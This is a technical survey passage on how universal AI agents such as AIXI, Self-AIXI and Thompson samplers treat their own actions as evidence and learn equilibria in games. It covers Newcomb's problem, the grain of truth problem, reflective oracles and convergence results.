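Philosophers have long used Newcomb's problem to debate whether an agent should treat its own action as evidence about the environment. The agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars. The closed box holds a million dollars if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The prediction has already been made, and the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. An agent that counts its choice as evidence of the prediction expects 900,000 dollars from taking the closed box alone and 101,000 from taking both. But whatever the closed box contains, taking both gives 1,000 dollars more.

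Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the action can't influence. In 2015, Everitt, Leike and Hutter extended both theories to sequences of decisions. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, their evidential agent plans with $\rho(x\mid ha)$, after updating its belief on the action. Their causal agent treats the action as an outside intervention and updates its belief only on percepts. They also considered an evidential theory that conditions on a whole policy instead of a single action.

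If the candidates don't predict the agent's actions, as in $\Gamma_2$, the evidential and causal agents are the same. They can differ when a candidate includes a policy, as for a Thompson sampling agent. On the earlier slot machines, such an agent draws A or B from its beliefs and pulls L if it draws A. If it treated the pull as an ordinary observation, its belief in A would rise from 0.5 to 1 before the machine had paid anything, since only the policy for A pulls L.

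*Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) derives the update that avoids this mistake. Ortega and Braun write the probability of a history as a product in causal order, with the environment chosen first and actions and observations alternating after that. As they put it, an agent can be surprised by its observations but not by actions it chose itself, so they replace the probability of each past action with 1 under every candidate. These factors then drop out of Bayes' rule, which leaves the update of $\Gamma_2$.

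*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that treating an action as an intervention is right for an agent outside the system it models, but that an agent inside the system makes its decision as part of the system's evolution. Treating that decision as an intervention is therefore artificial and discards useful evidence.

The slot machine and the dilemma seem to call for different answers because the action comes from a different source in each. The Thompson sampler's draw has no connection with the machine in front of it, so its pull can't be evidence about that machine. The copy's move and the agent's move come from the same code, so the two are correlated. A defender of causal decision theory can accept this correlation and still object that the copy's move doesn't depend on what the agent does now, so defecting gains 1 or 2 whatever the copy does. Two identical agents get 1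 each if they accept this argument and 3 each if they reject it.

In a 2019 Chinese article, Li argued that solving Newcomb's problem doesn't require a new decision theory. With suitable probabilities, the argument for taking both boxes is an extreme case of maximising expected utility, so the two don't conflict. Li treats the open question of how to compute the probabilities as a problem of inductive prediction. Universal induction and AIXI address that problem, so Li uses AIXI to discuss the causal questions.

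AIXI handles Newcomb's problem well if it faces the predictor many times. It sees the contents of the closed box only after choosing, so its class includes environments in which those contents depend on the choice. If it has tried both options often enough, these environments gain weight and it takes only the closed box. It doesn't need to know whether the predictor filled the box before or after the choice. In the original problem, however, the agent chooses only once and has no earlier rounds to learn from. AIXI's answer then depends on its prior, and therefore on which universal machine defines that prior.

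The solution also depends on when the agent sees the money. If both boxes are transparent, the contents are a percept that precedes the choice, so under the chronological condition the choice cannot affect their probability. An agent that cares only about the current round would then take both boxes.

### One prior for actions and percepts

The most direct way to make AIXI count its actions as evidence is to let one program generate both the actions and the percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studies this agent under the name joint AIXI. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's universal mixture to the whole sequence $a_1x_1a_2x_2\ldots$ and plans with the resulting percept predictions. Programs that would have produced the agent's past actions gain weight in the mixture.

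Joint AIXI can fail to learn one of the simplest possible environments, in which the only percept is a reward equal to the action, 0 or 1. The paper proves that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the joint mixture assigns to the correct rewards up to time t falls to zero as t grows. Under AIXI's own mixture, this probability always stays above a fixed positive number.

The theorem assumes that an adversary picks the actions, because joint AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than anything in its class and so need not follow any of its candidates. No program can generate the adversary's sequence of actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce it. After normalisation, the mixture learns to predict every deterministic computable environment that never stops emitting percepts, whatever the actions. Nobody knows whether this extends to random environments.

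The paper also shows that the policies cancel out of the predictions of percepts if the prior treats agent and environment as independent, so that each pair of a policy and an environment has weight $w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$. The result then agrees with AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor.

### An agent that predicts its own policy

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, updates a mixture $\zeta$ of policies on its actions and the usual mixture $\xi$ of environments on its percepts. Its actions therefore change its beliefs about its own policy but not its beliefs about the environment, as $\Gamma_2$ requires.

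Self-AIXI uses the self-model $\zeta$ in place of long-range planning. For each action, it calculates how much reward it would collect if it took that action now and then behaved as $\zeta$ predicts, and it chooses the action with the highest total. This choice improves slightly on its predicted behaviour. As $\zeta$ learns to predict these improvements, the agent can in effect look further ahead.

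Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under two main assumptions. The first is that $\zeta$ gives weight to the policy the agent follows. They did not construct a class of policies for which this holds, but later work did. The second is a "sensibly off-policy" condition, which limits how much the self-model's expected shortfall from the optimum can grow after an action the agent would not normally take. They conjectured that all reasonable classes meet this condition.

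*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture. For any fixed number of planning steps, it constructs a computable environment and a universal machine for which the agent does not converge to the optimal plan, even though the agent's prior assigns the truth positive probability.

For example, suppose button U gives a reward of 0.5 in every round. Button D gives no reward, but after two presses of D in a row, both buttons give 1 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, always pressing U is worth 5, and starting with two presses of D is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the self-model assigns probability close to 1 to the agent pressing U after every history, Self-AIXI expects to follow a press of D with U. It therefore values pressing D at only about 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and presses U.

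If the agent pressed D once, it would see that a second press is worth 9 and press D again. Its self-model is wrong about what it would do after D, but it never presses D and so never discovers the error. The same problem arose with the untried lever, except that here the false belief is about the agent itself. An agent that planned two steps ahead would find the better plan here, but it would fail in the same way if the better plan required a longer sequence of presses.

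### Playing against a probable copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the two sets of beliefs into a single prior over universes, so an agent's action can change what it believes about the environment, and a percept can change what it believes about itself. The paper calls the prior decoupled if every universe has weight $w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$, and coupled otherwise. If the prior is decoupled and every universe gives every history positive probability, the agent that plans optimally in $\rho$ behaves exactly like the ordinary Bayesian agent of $\Gamma_2$.

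A coupled prior can lead agents to cooperate even if they don't know at first that they are copies. In the paper's example, two agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy and probability $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic policies.

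Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects in each of the first $k$ rounds if the other player does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has had to account for one policy, which has probability $m_k$. The alternative has had to account for two, with probability $m_k^2$. The belief that the other is a copy is then

$$c_k=\frac{\alpha m_k}{\alpha m_k+(1-\alpha)m_k^2}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

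Cooperating yields 1 more than defecting against a copy and 1 less against an independent player. The agent therefore cooperates once $c_k$ exceeds one half, or equivalently once $m_k$ falls below $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

For instance, let $\alpha=0.1$, so that the agents cooperate once $m_k$ falls below 0.111. Suppose 5 percent of the prior weight is on policies that always answer defection with defection. Of the other policies, half of those still defecting, by weight, stop in each round. Then $m_k$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.525, 0.288, 0.169 and 0.109, so the agents defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth on. With $\alpha=0.04$, the threshold is 0.042. Since $m_k$ never falls below 0.05, the agents defect forever.

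An ordinary Bayesian agent can reach the same result without counting its actions as evidence. The paper adds one candidate to the agent's class, a copy environment in which the other player always makes the agent's current move, and gives it weight $\alpha$. The formula for $c_k$ is the same, so this agent also switches to cooperation after four rounds. It believes its cooperation causes the other player's. This is false because neither player sees the other's move before choosing, but two such agents always make the same move, so they never see anything that contradicts the belief.

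One of the two priors is easier to justify. A universe with two identical agents has a description roughly half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a preference for simplicity favours copies, but it does not support the copy environment. The paper also proves that the Solomonoff prior over universes is coupled for every choice of universal machine, provided there are at least two actions and two percepts. In some universes, the coupled weight exceeds $w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$ by an arbitrarily large factor.

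Coupling can also improve prediction. Suppose two players each follow a policy with prior weight 0.01, and $\alpha=0.1$. If their policies are the same, the universe has a weight of about 0.0011 instead of 0.0001, which lowers the upper bound on total prediction error from 9.2 to 6.8. If the policies are different, the bound rises by only 0.1. The actual errors may not differ as much as the bounds. But averaged over universes, weighted by the prior, the coupled mixture predicts at least as well as the decoupled one.

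### Equilibria for agents that model themselves

The paper replaces subjective equilibrium with a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each agent's policy must be best according to its own mixture $\rho$, and $\rho$ must correctly predict everything that happens, including the agent's own actions.

The second condition causes a problem with actions that nobody takes. If both players are certain to cooperate, $\rho$ gives defection probability zero, so it doesn't determine how the other player would respond to defection. The paper resolves this with a "conditional completion", which treats $\rho$ as the limit of mixtures that give every action positive probability.

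Several completions may be possible, and the equilibrium depends on which one the agent uses. In a single round with the original payoffs, one series of mixtures gives mutual cooperation probability $1-\varepsilon$ and mutual defection probability $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. An agent with this completion expects that if it defects, the environment will too, so cooperating is worth 3, defecting is worth 1, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If another series instead gives probability $\varepsilon$ to the case where only the agent defects, defecting is worth 5 and mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Both series converge to certain mutual cooperation, so whether it is an equilibrium depends, as in the hiring game, on a belief about a move that never occurs.

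In an *embedded equilibrium*, all the agents share one distribution over the universes that the links between them allow, rather than each choosing a completion privately. They use this distribution to judge what would follow an action that no one takes. The definition gives Nash equilibria when the other players' policies are held fixed under the distribution, while mutual cooperation qualifies when the players are copies under it. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but not the other way round.

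The main convergence results all assume that each agent's prior gives weight to the true universe (a "grain of truth") and has the grain of uncertainty.

| Further assumptions | What the agents' play approaches |
|---|---|
| Optimal planning in a repeated game; agents see all moves and know their own payoffs | a subjective embedded equilibrium |
| The same, and all agents use the same mixture $\rho$ | an embedded equilibrium |
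| Optimal planning in any environment, where agents may see different things | a subjective embedded equilibrium in which private histories can correlate the agents' choices |
| Any environment; a fixed number of planning steps; the sensibly off-policy condition and two further conditions on $\rho$ | an approximate version of the same |
| Any environment; a planning horizon that grows without limit and errors that shrink to zero | an approximate version of the same |

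The assumption about the true universe is stronger than in $\Gamma_2$, where the true environment did not depend on the agent's prior. A universe contains the agent's policy, which depends on its prior, so changing the prior also changes which universe is true.

Subjective embedded equilibrium rules out almost nothing in general environments. The paper proves that any deterministic policies form such an equilibrium under some beliefs, because an agent can believe that every deviation leads to disaster. The same is true of ordinary subjective equilibrium. The two concepts allow the same behaviour in these environments because a percept can depend on the action, so an ordinary agent can represent any evidential link as a causal one.

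Counting actions as evidence can even make a false belief harder to correct. In the earlier example, the untried lever was worth trying if the agent's belief in the good case was above 1/11. An agent with a belief of 0.2 would value trying it at 5.6, compared with 5 for the known lever. But if the agent's prior over universes is coupled so that its belief in the good case drops to 0.05 whenever it tries the lever, trying is worth only 4.775. The agent then stays with the known lever, although a belief of 0.2 would have been high enough for an ordinary Bayesian agent to try the other one.

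## When the environment contains other learning agents

Most other players have their own goals, and they learn from the agent's moves while it learns from theirs. The agent can still treat them all as part of one unknown environment, but its prior must then cover players who reason as well as it does.

### Folding the other players into nature

Suppose two players act at the same time in every cycle. The rules of the game, $G$, take both actions and give the probabilities of both players' next percepts. Each player sees only its own actions and percepts, although a percept may include the other's move. Let $a$ and $x$ be player 1's actions and percepts, $b$ and $y$ player 2's, and $h_{k-1}$ the full record of both up to cycle $k$. Player 1 then faces the environment

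$$\nu(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})=\sum_{b_{1:n},\,y_{1:n}}\ \prod_{k=1}^{n}\pi_2(b_k\mid b_1y_1\ldots b_{k-1}y_{k-1})\;G(x_ky_k\mid h_{k-1}a_kb_k)$$

The sum covers everything player 2 might have done and seen. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) calls $\nu$ the player's subjective environment. Player 1's own policy does not appear in the formula, and $\nu$ meets the chronological condition, so it is an ordinary environment measure. With more players, the formula includes one policy for each of the others.

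For example, an opponent in a card game gets a good card half the time. It always bets with a good card and bets with a bad one a third of the time. Player 1 therefore sees a bet with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 2/3, and after a bet the opponent reveals a good card with probability 0.5 / (2/3) = 3/4. These two probabilities are part of Player 1's environment, although neither appears in the rules or the opponent's policy.

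Nature's type is now a combination of rules and policies. If player 1 knows the rules, it is uncertain only about the policies. An opponent that learns still counts as a single fixed policy.

The regress of beliefs that troubled Harsanyi returns here, though. Unlike a slot machine, player 2 has beliefs about player 1, including about what player 1 believes, and its policy depends on them.

### The grain of truth problem

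Bayes' rule reliably leads to correct predictions only if the prior gives the truth positive probability, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. When two Bayesian players each follow a best reply to their own prior, both can have a grain of truth only if the class of policies they consider contains those best replies. The grain of truth problem is to find a class that has this property and is still large enough to be interesting.

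Some small classes of policies contain a best reply to any prior over the class. Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each policy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until someone defects, and then defects forever. One policy has no such round and never defects first. After a defection, the other player will defect forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before that, a player only has to choose when to stop cooperating, if ever. The class contains a policy for each choice, so it contains a best reply whatever the prior. Two players who follow these policies either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

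The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2016) points out that adding tit for tat can break this. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose a player with a discount factor of 0.9 gives probability 0.8 to an opponent that always defects and 0.2 to tit for tat. Its best plan is to defect first and, if the other player cooperated, to cooperate from then on. This is worth 3.415, while the best plan that starts by cooperating is worth 3.3. But the best plan is not in the class, because it keeps cooperating after the opponent retaliates in the second round, which neither tit for tat nor any of the original policies would do.

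### Matching pennies against computable opponents

A natural response is to include every computable policy in the prior. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the sides match, and player 2 wins 1 if they differ. Suppose they play forever, each cares only about the current round, and each has a prior that gives positive weight to all computable policies and only those.

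Player 1 can lose only finitely often to a deterministic opponent in this class. Player 1 shows the side it thinks the opponent is more likely to show, so it loses only when it gave the opponent's actual choice a probability of at most one half. Each loss therefore at least doubles the weight of the opponent's true policy, and no other round lowers it. If that policy starts with a weight of 1/1,000, player 1 can lose at most nine times, since a tenth doubling would push the weight above 1.

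Player 1's policy can't be computable. If it were, a computable opponent could run the policy on the history and show the opposite side. Player 1 would then lose every time, which contradicts the limit of finitely many losses. Randomising doesn't help, because the opponent could estimate player 1's probabilities closely enough to show a side that player 1 picks at most 55 percent of the time.

The same argument applies to player 2. Each player gives weight zero to the policy that the other actually follows.

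Making the players more powerful doesn't solve this. Suppose both have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program ever stops. They can then predict ordinary programs. But as MIRI explains, they can't predict other users of a halting oracle, who could find out the prediction and do the opposite. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same obstacle for every deterministic oracle. The best predictor for programs that use a given oracle needs a stronger oracle, and programs that use the stronger oracle need a predictor that is stronger still.

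### What players with a grain of truth learn

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed what follows if players do have a grain of truth. Their theorem covers infinitely repeated games and makes these assumptions:

- each player knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's past moves;
- each player's beliefs treat the others' strategies as independent of one another;
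- each player maximises its expected discounted payoff under those beliefs;
- every event that can really happen with positive probability also has positive probability under each player's beliefs.

The last condition, called absolute continuity, is slightly weaker than giving the true strategies positive weight. Players don't need to know one another's payoffs or to believe that the others are rational.

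Then, for any small $\varepsilon$, with probability 1 there is a finite time after which play stays close to that of an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its strategy.

First, updating makes each player's predictions of future play accurate, which leaves the players close to a subjective equilibrium. Then, because everyone can see who deviates, we can construct new strategies that keep the same path of play but make the others respond to any one player's deviation exactly as that player had expected. No player expected to gain by deviating against those responses, so no player gains by deviating from the new strategies, which therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

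The fourth assumption matters for the result. According to *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Nyarko showed in 1998 that under a similar but weaker condition, players with different priors can settle into a subjective equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium.

### Why the assumption looked impossible to meet

The only Nash equilibrium of a single round of matching pennies is for both players to show each side half the time. If Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to very impatient players, their play must eventually resemble coin tossing. Yet a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply, and a good learner could predict and beat a player who is deterministic.

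John Nachbar turned this tension into an impossibility theorem, in papers of 1997 and 2005. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise it, in games like matching pennies no class of policies can have all of these properties:

- each player learns to predict the other;
- the class contains simple variations of its members, such as the same policy with heads and tails swapped;
- for every randomising policy, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the first policy gives more than some fixed minimum probability;
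- each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

To see the conflict in matching pennies, let $\pi$ be player 1's nearly best reply and $\pi'$ the deterministic policy that takes only $\pi$'s likely actions. The class also contains an opponent that shows the opposite of whatever $\pi'$ would show. If player 1 learns to predict this opponent, $\pi$ shows the predicted side almost every time, so $\pi'$ shows it too. But the opponent shows the opposite of $\pi'$, so player 1's prediction was wrong.

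*Impossibility of predicting* (Foster and Young, 2012) raises an objection based on uncertainty about payoffs. It shows that in some very simple games of incomplete information, players almost never learn to predict one another, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a win with heads pays player 1 an extra amount $\delta$, drawn from a continuous distribution. An impatient player 1 randomises only if it believes player 2 will show heads with probability exactly $1/(2+\delta)$. There are only countably many finite histories, so player 1's belief takes only countably many values, and the chance that any of them is exactly right is zero. Player 1 therefore never randomises. Either player 2 fails to predict player 1, or player 2 predicts correctly and wins every round, which means player 1 fails to predict player 2.

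### An oracle that is allowed to toss a coin

Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle in 2015 to get around this problem. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given history, outputs heads with probability above a threshold $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher than $p$ and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

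Because the oracle can randomise, it can handle a program built to contradict it. The program queries the oracle on whether it will output heads with probability above one half, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would always output tails, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output heads. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with probability exactly one half, which is the only case where the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

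The oracle also fills in the missing probability of programs that may never stop. If a program outputs heads with probability 0.5, tails with probability 0.3, and otherwise never stops, the oracle assigns heads a definite probability between 0.5 and 0.7. Every program therefore defines a proper policy. Wyeth and colleagues prove that there are oracles that answer all questions consistently. They use a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash also used to prove that equilibria exist.

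A player can use the oracle to predict an opponent without simulating it, which avoids the infinite regress of two programs that each simulate the other. The player asks the oracle whether the opponent's probability of playing heads is above 1/2, then asks about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1,024.

The player also needs the oracle to choose an action, because approximation alone can't confirm an exact tie. It writes a program that outputs "L" with probability

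$$\tfrac12\big[V(\text{L})-V(\text{R})+1\big]$$

and asks whether this is above one half, with values on a scale from 0 to 1. If L is worth 0.6 and R 0.5, the probability is 0.55 and the player takes L. If they tie, the oracle's random answer decides, and either action is a best reply.

### The solution and how it gets around the objections

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed a large class of policies with a grain of truth. It contains every policy that a program with access to a fixed reflective oracle can compute, including all computable policies. It also contains the Bayesian mixture over the class, once the oracle has filled in any missing probability, and the best replies to that mixture. Two Bayesian players can therefore each give positive weight to the policy the other is following.

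Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this class because the class lacks the third property. It contains a policy that, in each round $t$, queries the oracle for what the $t$-th program on a list of all programs would probably do and then does the opposite. Any deterministic policy in the class is also on the list. If it is the $k$-th program, then in round $k$ it takes an action that the first policy would never take in that round.

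The reply to Foster and Young is narrower. Wyeth and colleagues point out that their own class is countable, so it cannot include payoffs perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle's random answers can also adjust the players' predictions so that two actions have exactly the same value. But a number drawn from a continuous distribution is uncomputable with probability 1, so Foster and Young's theorem still holds for the games it describes, and the positive result covers games whose payoffs a program can compute.

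### Repeated games with known rules

In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein suggested that their class also met Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper did not construct the necessary class of strategies or prove that the conditions were met. They provided both the construction and the proof.

Each player's belief about each opponent is a single policy $\zeta$, which dominates every policy in the class, just as the universal mixture dominates every computable environment. A player that starts from $\zeta$ therefore learns to predict any opponent in the class. The program for $\zeta$ has to rescale its probabilities as it runs, so it queries the oracle about its own earlier predictions.

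If all players are Bayesian and start from such beliefs, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to every computable repeated game in which players see all moves and know their own payoffs. In matching pennies with very impatient players, both eventually show heads and tails about equally often, but they need not play this way from the start. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a Bayesian who has seen an opponent mostly choose rock may well choose paper instead of randomising.

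The result is a Nash equilibrium of the whole repeated game, which can differ from an equilibrium of a single round. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient players who cooperate as long as nobody defects are in such an equilibrium, and so are players who always defect. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach.

### Games with unknown rules

If the players don't know the rules, a grain of truth is not enough to make Bayesian players approach a Nash equilibrium. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show this with the dogmatic priors that can make AIXI follow almost any policy. For example, suppose two players each show a coin, and player 1 wins if the coins match while player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two rounds in three and player 2 wins one. Each could win every round by adapting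 to the other, player 1 by always showing heads and player 2 by showing the opposite of player 1's pattern. But neither tries, because each expects never to win again if it deviates.

Thompson sampling avoids this because it keeps exploring. The candidates now include every environment that a program with the oracle can compute, so a player doesn't have to know that other players exist. If the others use policies from the oracle class, each player's subjective environment is one of the candidates. The guarantee for a single Thompson sampler therefore applies to each player, and each player's expected shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero.

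It follows that for any $\varepsilon$, the probability that a player's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply goes to 1. For instance, once the expected shortfall has fallen to 0.001, the chance of a shortfall of 0.05 or more is at most 2 percent. When every player's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply, the policies form an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium from that point on. The game can be any computable game, including one long game in which no situation recurs.

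Thompson sampling itself must belong to the oracle class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it does only for priors whose weights add up to 1 and that the oracle can compute to any precision. The simplicity prior behind AIXI doesn't qualify, since its weights add up to less than 1 and a player drawing an environment from it might never get one.

The guarantee also implies little about how well the players do. Suppose a Thompson sampler plays the prisoner's dilemma against someone who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. As long as the sampler cooperates, it never rules out environments in which defection goes unpunished, so it will eventually draw one and defect. Its reward then falls permanently from 3/4 per round to 1/4. From that moment, defecting is a best reply, so the two players are in equilibrium in the theorem's sense.

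The equilibrium reached therefore depends on what the players know and how they choose.

| What the players know | How they choose | What the theorems guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The rules and one another's policies | Best reply | A subgame perfect equilibrium exists in the oracle class |
| The rules of a repeated game and all past moves | Best policy for their beliefs, with a grain of truth | Play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, after some time |
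| Neither the rules nor the policies | Best policy for their beliefs | No general convergence |
| Neither the rules nor the policies | Thompson sampling | Nearly best replies, with probability approaching 1 |

Only the first row covers behaviour after every history. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note that players who don't know the game at the start can't achieve this, because they can't learn about parts of the game they never reach.

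With a single agent, perfect Bayesian equilibrium held from the first cycle, whatever the prior. With several agents, each Bayesian player is still in such an equilibrium with its own subjective environment, if we treat the other players as part of nature, which follows its type. Nash equilibrium also requires each policy to be a best reply to what the other players actually do, so reaching it takes time and requires a grain of truth. Thompson samplers can reach Nash equilibrium approximately, even though they don't choose the action that is best under their own beliefs.

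### What "limit-computable" costs

No reflective oracle is computable, but some are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses for each answer that converges to the right one, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. With such an oracle, the Thompson sampling strategies are also limit-computable.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's program searches a tree of partial oracles. At level $k$, it answers each of the first $k$ questions with a probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It then runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and checks whether the answers are consistent with the programs' outputs. If they are, it moves to the next level, and if no consistent extension exists, it backtracks. It revises each level only finitely often, so the answers converge to a reflective oracle.

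At level 5, each of five questions already has 33 possible answers, which gives about 39 million combinations. A player who stops the search early to make a move may also be using answers that the program would later revise. Limit-computability therefore shows that the strategies can be approximated in principle, but it doesn't provide a practical way to play.

Another drawback is that all the players must use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers each run a program that picks whichever side of the road the other is more likely to pick. It is consistent for both to drive on the left or for both to drive on the right, so different reflective oracles can give different answers. Drivers with different oracles could collide even though each was certain of what the other would do. More generally, a policy that one player computes with its oracle may be missing from the class that another player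 builds with a different oracle, in which case the grain of truth is lost. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people in general, but they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also relies on a variant of the reflective oracle to give its self-predicting agents a grain of truth about universes that contain other such agents.

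### Work from 2026

Kusum relaxes the requirement that the prior cover everything for a predictor that observes a sequence of bits without influencing it. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before it, while the others follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original mixture can fail to learn even this pattern, but Kusum proves that the best reflective predictor learns such partial rules. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and uses the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. This hypothesis is in the reflective class, so the length of the rule limits the predictor's total disadvantage against it. The result suggests that a player might learn an opponent's regular habits even if its class does not contain the whole opponent, but Kusum does not extend the result to games.

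*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies Kalai and Lehrer's reasoning to agents built on language models. Such an agent samples one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy and replies to that, instead of computing an exact best reply to all its beliefs. Under assumptions the paper describes as mild and realistic, these agents eventually play nearly best replies in infinitely repeated games, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. An agent that doesn't know its own average payoffs can sample a hypothesis about those too. As in Kalai and Lehrer's result, the guarantee covers only the path that play actually takes.
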